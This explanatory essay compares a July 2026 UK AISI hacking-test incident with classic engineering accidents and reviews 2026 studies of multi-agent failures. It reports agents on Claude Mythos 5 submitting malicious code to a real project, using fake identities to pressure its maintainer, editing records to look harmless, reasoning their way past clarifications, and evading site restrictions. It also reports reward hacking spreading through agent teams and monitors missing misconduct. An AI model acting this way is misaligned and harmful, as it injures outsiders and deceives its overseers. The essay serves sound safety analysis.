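An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it work through a long task on its own. In July 2026, agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Investigators found no resulting harm, so Perrow would have called the event an incident rather than an accident. It is still worth comparing with the earlier disasters because AISI and Anthropic both examined it in detail.

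### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the most a model could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI also did not tell the agents to avoid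 deceiving people, because the instruction had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

The setup made the conduct possible but does not fully explain it. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, which the maintainer refused to do. When somebody questioned the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, and it acted this way even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

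One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but the runs could affect one another through a public website. The gash in Perrow's tanker similarly created a connection that the designers had not intended.

### Applying the four questions

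Most of what went wrong came from relying on the model to stay within its task. AISI allowed it open access to the internet, switched off the filters, gave no instruction about deceiving people and built no dedicated monitoring. Uber's design choices similarly all relied on the operator watching the road. The faulty instructions were a separate mistake, but similar conduct occurred without them.

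AISI did not anticipate how far the agents would go. Even if it could not have foreseen the fake identities, it had reason to expect the general danger. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but in both cases the model pursues its task in a way its testers did not intend. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment soon enough.

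Staff easily stopped the agents once they looked. AISI ended every run within an hour of receiving an alert about unusual network traffic on the morning of 28 July. But the conduct had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, were watching their instruments and still could not tell what was wrong.

It is debatable whether AISI did anything seriously wrong. It followed common practice and published its report within about a week, but it wrote there that it already used fine-grained network access controls in all its other evaluations. Knight similarly had an automatic shutdown for one of its trading groups but none for its router. AISI's omission was more serious than an ordinary slip, though nothing suggests the kind of concealment that investigators found at Boeing.

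These answers point to a component failure. The failed components were AISI's test procedure and the model, though it is less obvious what "failed" means for the model.

### What it means for a trained model to fail

An engineer could read in MCAS's written requirements that the system relied on one vane and could repeat its commands, and could work out the danger without flying the aircraft. Mythos 5 has no corresponding rule about strangers that an engineer could find and correct. Its behavior came from training, which adjusts a vast number of numerical values, and nobody has written down what it should do in every situation.

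Under the narrow definition, a component fails only if it departs from its specification. It is hard to say that Mythos 5 failed in this sense, because it has no complete specification. Human employees don't have one either, but an employee who invented identities to get malicious code accepted would plainly have done wrong. Perrow counts operators among a system's components, and an agent resembles an operator because it too can do wrong without having a complete specification. It also resembles a design, because every copy of the model has the same tendencies.

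An experiment by AISI researchers suggests that a model can also be judged by comparing its actions with its own answers. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment just before the agent submitted the code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. The original summary misleadingly described real people as simulated. The researchers corrected this and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the agent continue in a simulation that could not reach the internet, and separately asked the model about the situation.

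When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test, but it still continued the attack in every run when given all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was not. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI planted by the test's designers because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The clearly bad reasons all supported the conclusion that allowed the attack, a pattern that Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favored conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks, but they didn't have enough information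 about the training to confirm this.

Mythos 5 therefore failed by the standard of its own answers. This standard is imperfect because the result depends on the question. The researchers found a clear gap between answers and actions in six models when they asked about harm, but in three when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The same team built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

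| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
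| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops only when it meets obstacles may go further once it can overcome them.

Anthropic's newer models look much safer, but they were also more likely to recognize that their behavior was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it concluded that its tool results were fabricated.

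Measured rates of misbehavior also depend heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's figures are 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 60% for Mythos 5. Both tests showed an improvement, but their rates for the newer model differ by a factor of about 100.

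Even Opus 5.5's clean record is limited evidence. By the formula for failure-free testing, 300 runs without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, and only if the runs were independent and resembled real use. When Boeing repaired MCAS, an engineer could read the new rules and confirm that one faulty vane would no longer trigger repeated commands, but nobody can yet confirm a repair to a trained model this way.

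### Failures that arise between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams. Perrow's theory might seem to apply especially well to teams, because a team can fail even if each agent would have done well alone. Three studies from late 2026 measured such failures.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. They compared one agent working alone with a team of one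 manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone.

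The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole, notice harm to patients or try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher with a lone agent than with a team. When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviors, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the researchers observed the behaviors instead of controlling them, and the same analysis explained less of the gap on the news task.

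Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, which fits Perrow's distrust of backups. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program. The study tested only Anthropic's models, and with one of them this combination closed just part of the gap on the news task.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents. The experiments used 20,111 agents, most running on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so only a program that cheated could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report a problem it could not solve. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents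 that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents lowered the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

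The agents in those two studies shared a goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent served a different user, and the users competed for something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. *Worse Together* compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for everyone, across 77 scenarios and five models. On the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator but 30% as a team whose members could message one another. Agents in larger teams often left the work to others. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

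Missing information was only part of the problem. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5's clinic team failed to book some urgent patients in time. In 80% of those cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Boeing's engineers likewise had most of the facts about MCAS, but no one acted on them. Messaging lowered the success rate of Opus 5's clinic teams from 81% to 70%. Clearer booking instructions raised it to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, but the most effective remedy varied by setting.

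### Are these system accidents?

The failures are closer to design faults than to system accidents. They resemble system accidents in that every agent may do its own job adequately while the group does badly, but they are repeatable, which is strong evidence against a system accident. If an interaction appears in 94% of trials, a designer can find it before putting the team to work. The studies include remedies for several of the failures.

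Designers can also test for conduct like Mythos 5's. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports such a test, which AISI ran before the model's public release. Developers can therefore no longer reasonably claim to be surprised when an agent attacks outsiders during a hacking test.

Designers can know that a type of failure exists without knowing where it will occur. The sepsis and news results show that the same model can be the worst in one team and the best in another, and designers can test only the arrangements they think of. The designers of the filter on Flight 72 faced the same limitation, since they had checked single faults carefully but did not suspect repeated spikes.

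Testing is hardest when the agents belong to different people. A company can test all its own agents together in a simulation, but nobody controls all the agents that may meet in a public booking system or on a software site. The trading firms in the Flash Crash were in the same position, since each knew only its own program. Among current uses of AI agents, a system accident in Perrow's sense is most likely in these shared settings.

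### One unchecked input

Boeing let a single vane trigger MCAS, and an AI agent may depend in a similar way on a single sentence in its instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Checking the connection separately, or blocking it, would have prevented the harm regardless of the instructions.

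The lesson applies less strongly to agents because a correct input may not be enough. MCAS would have stayed off if it had received the true angle of attack. Mythos 5 continued its attack after 16 accurate clarifications, so a second source of information would have helped only if the model had acted on it.

An independent second opinion is also harder to find when one copy of a model checks another's work, because copies tend to make the same choices. In experiments reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. With one model, none of the 24 groups finished all eight when every member saw the same number in its instructions, but nine groups did when the members saw different numbers. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) attributes a harmful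 shared choice to identical models receiving the same warning.

However, a copy of a model can evidently catch another copy's cheating when it has a different job. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, even though it ran on the same model as the agents that cheated. A copy is less likely to help when both copies start from the same false premise.

### People as safeguards

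Uber relied on an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had little to do on most laps and stopped watching. In the July test, the software project's maintainer, who had no part in the test, blocked the malicious code. The maintainer had an easier job than Vasquez, who had to notice a danger and act within seconds. The code could not enter the project until someone approved it, so a delay or a moment's inattention would have done no harm.

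It is therefore better to require people's approval than to ask them to watch. But reviewers can become complacent too, especially if agents send them hundreds of harmless changes for every bad one. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The lesson of Uber's crash is weaker for AI agents in one respect, because software can monitor them without its attention lapsing. But the software can still be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions appear justified. A monitor also needs the right records. Anthropic's first search for unauthorized access covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a January incident, because it left out a set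 of tests that also had internet access.

### Automatic limits

Of the three cases, Knight's lesson applies best to AI agents. An automatic limit would have stopped the router even if no one understood the fault, and a block on network access would have stopped Mythos 5 whatever its reasoning. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) adopts this principle, holding that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens and finer controls on internet access.

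Setting limits is harder for an agent than for a router. Each of Knight's unwanted trades did only a little damage, so a cap on the total would have worked. An agent can do serious harm with one message, so its limits have to specify whom it may contact and what it may change. Strict limits also make an agent much less useful, just as slow streets made Uber's car safer and less profitable.

Knight's router also did nothing to get around its price cap, whereas in the July test an agent used an anonymity network to get past some of the software site's restrictions. Shutting down an agent does not undo what it has already done. Later runs used accounts that an earlier run had created, and AISI needed the site's help to remove what the agents had left behind.

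### Negligence or a sign of unavoidable accidents

There is a strong case that these incidents were ordinary negligence. AISI ran a hazardous kind of test with open internet access and no one assigned to watch, although it already knew how to restrict access. The four incidents at Anthropic came from one partner's configuration mistake. Better checks would have prevented all of them without any advance in the science of AI. According to eWeek, Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls had contributed to the July incident but also blamed the model's behavior.

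The opposing view starts from that behavior. AISI sees "a shift in the risk landscape", in which capable agents may cause harm without anyone misusing them. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents, so the problem is not confined to one developer or one badly run test. In AISI's simulations, the rate of attacks rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra as the models became more capable. If developers cannot fully specify good behavior or confirm that training has produced it, some agents will misbehave, and if enough agents are in use, some will find a gap in the controls.

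This argument is persuasive about misbehavior but less so about accidents. Uber also knew that its software would sometimes fail, which made its lack of safeguards harder to excuse. Designers can plan for an expected failure by limiting what an agent can reach. The trend is also mixed, since Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, though some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the test.

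Negligence is therefore the better explanation of the July incident. The argument that such accidents are unavoidable will become stronger if agents cause harm despite restricted access, working monitors and required approvals, through a combination that nobody had tested. None of the incidents that AISI or Anthropic disclosed fits that description, because the agent had an open internet connection in each one.
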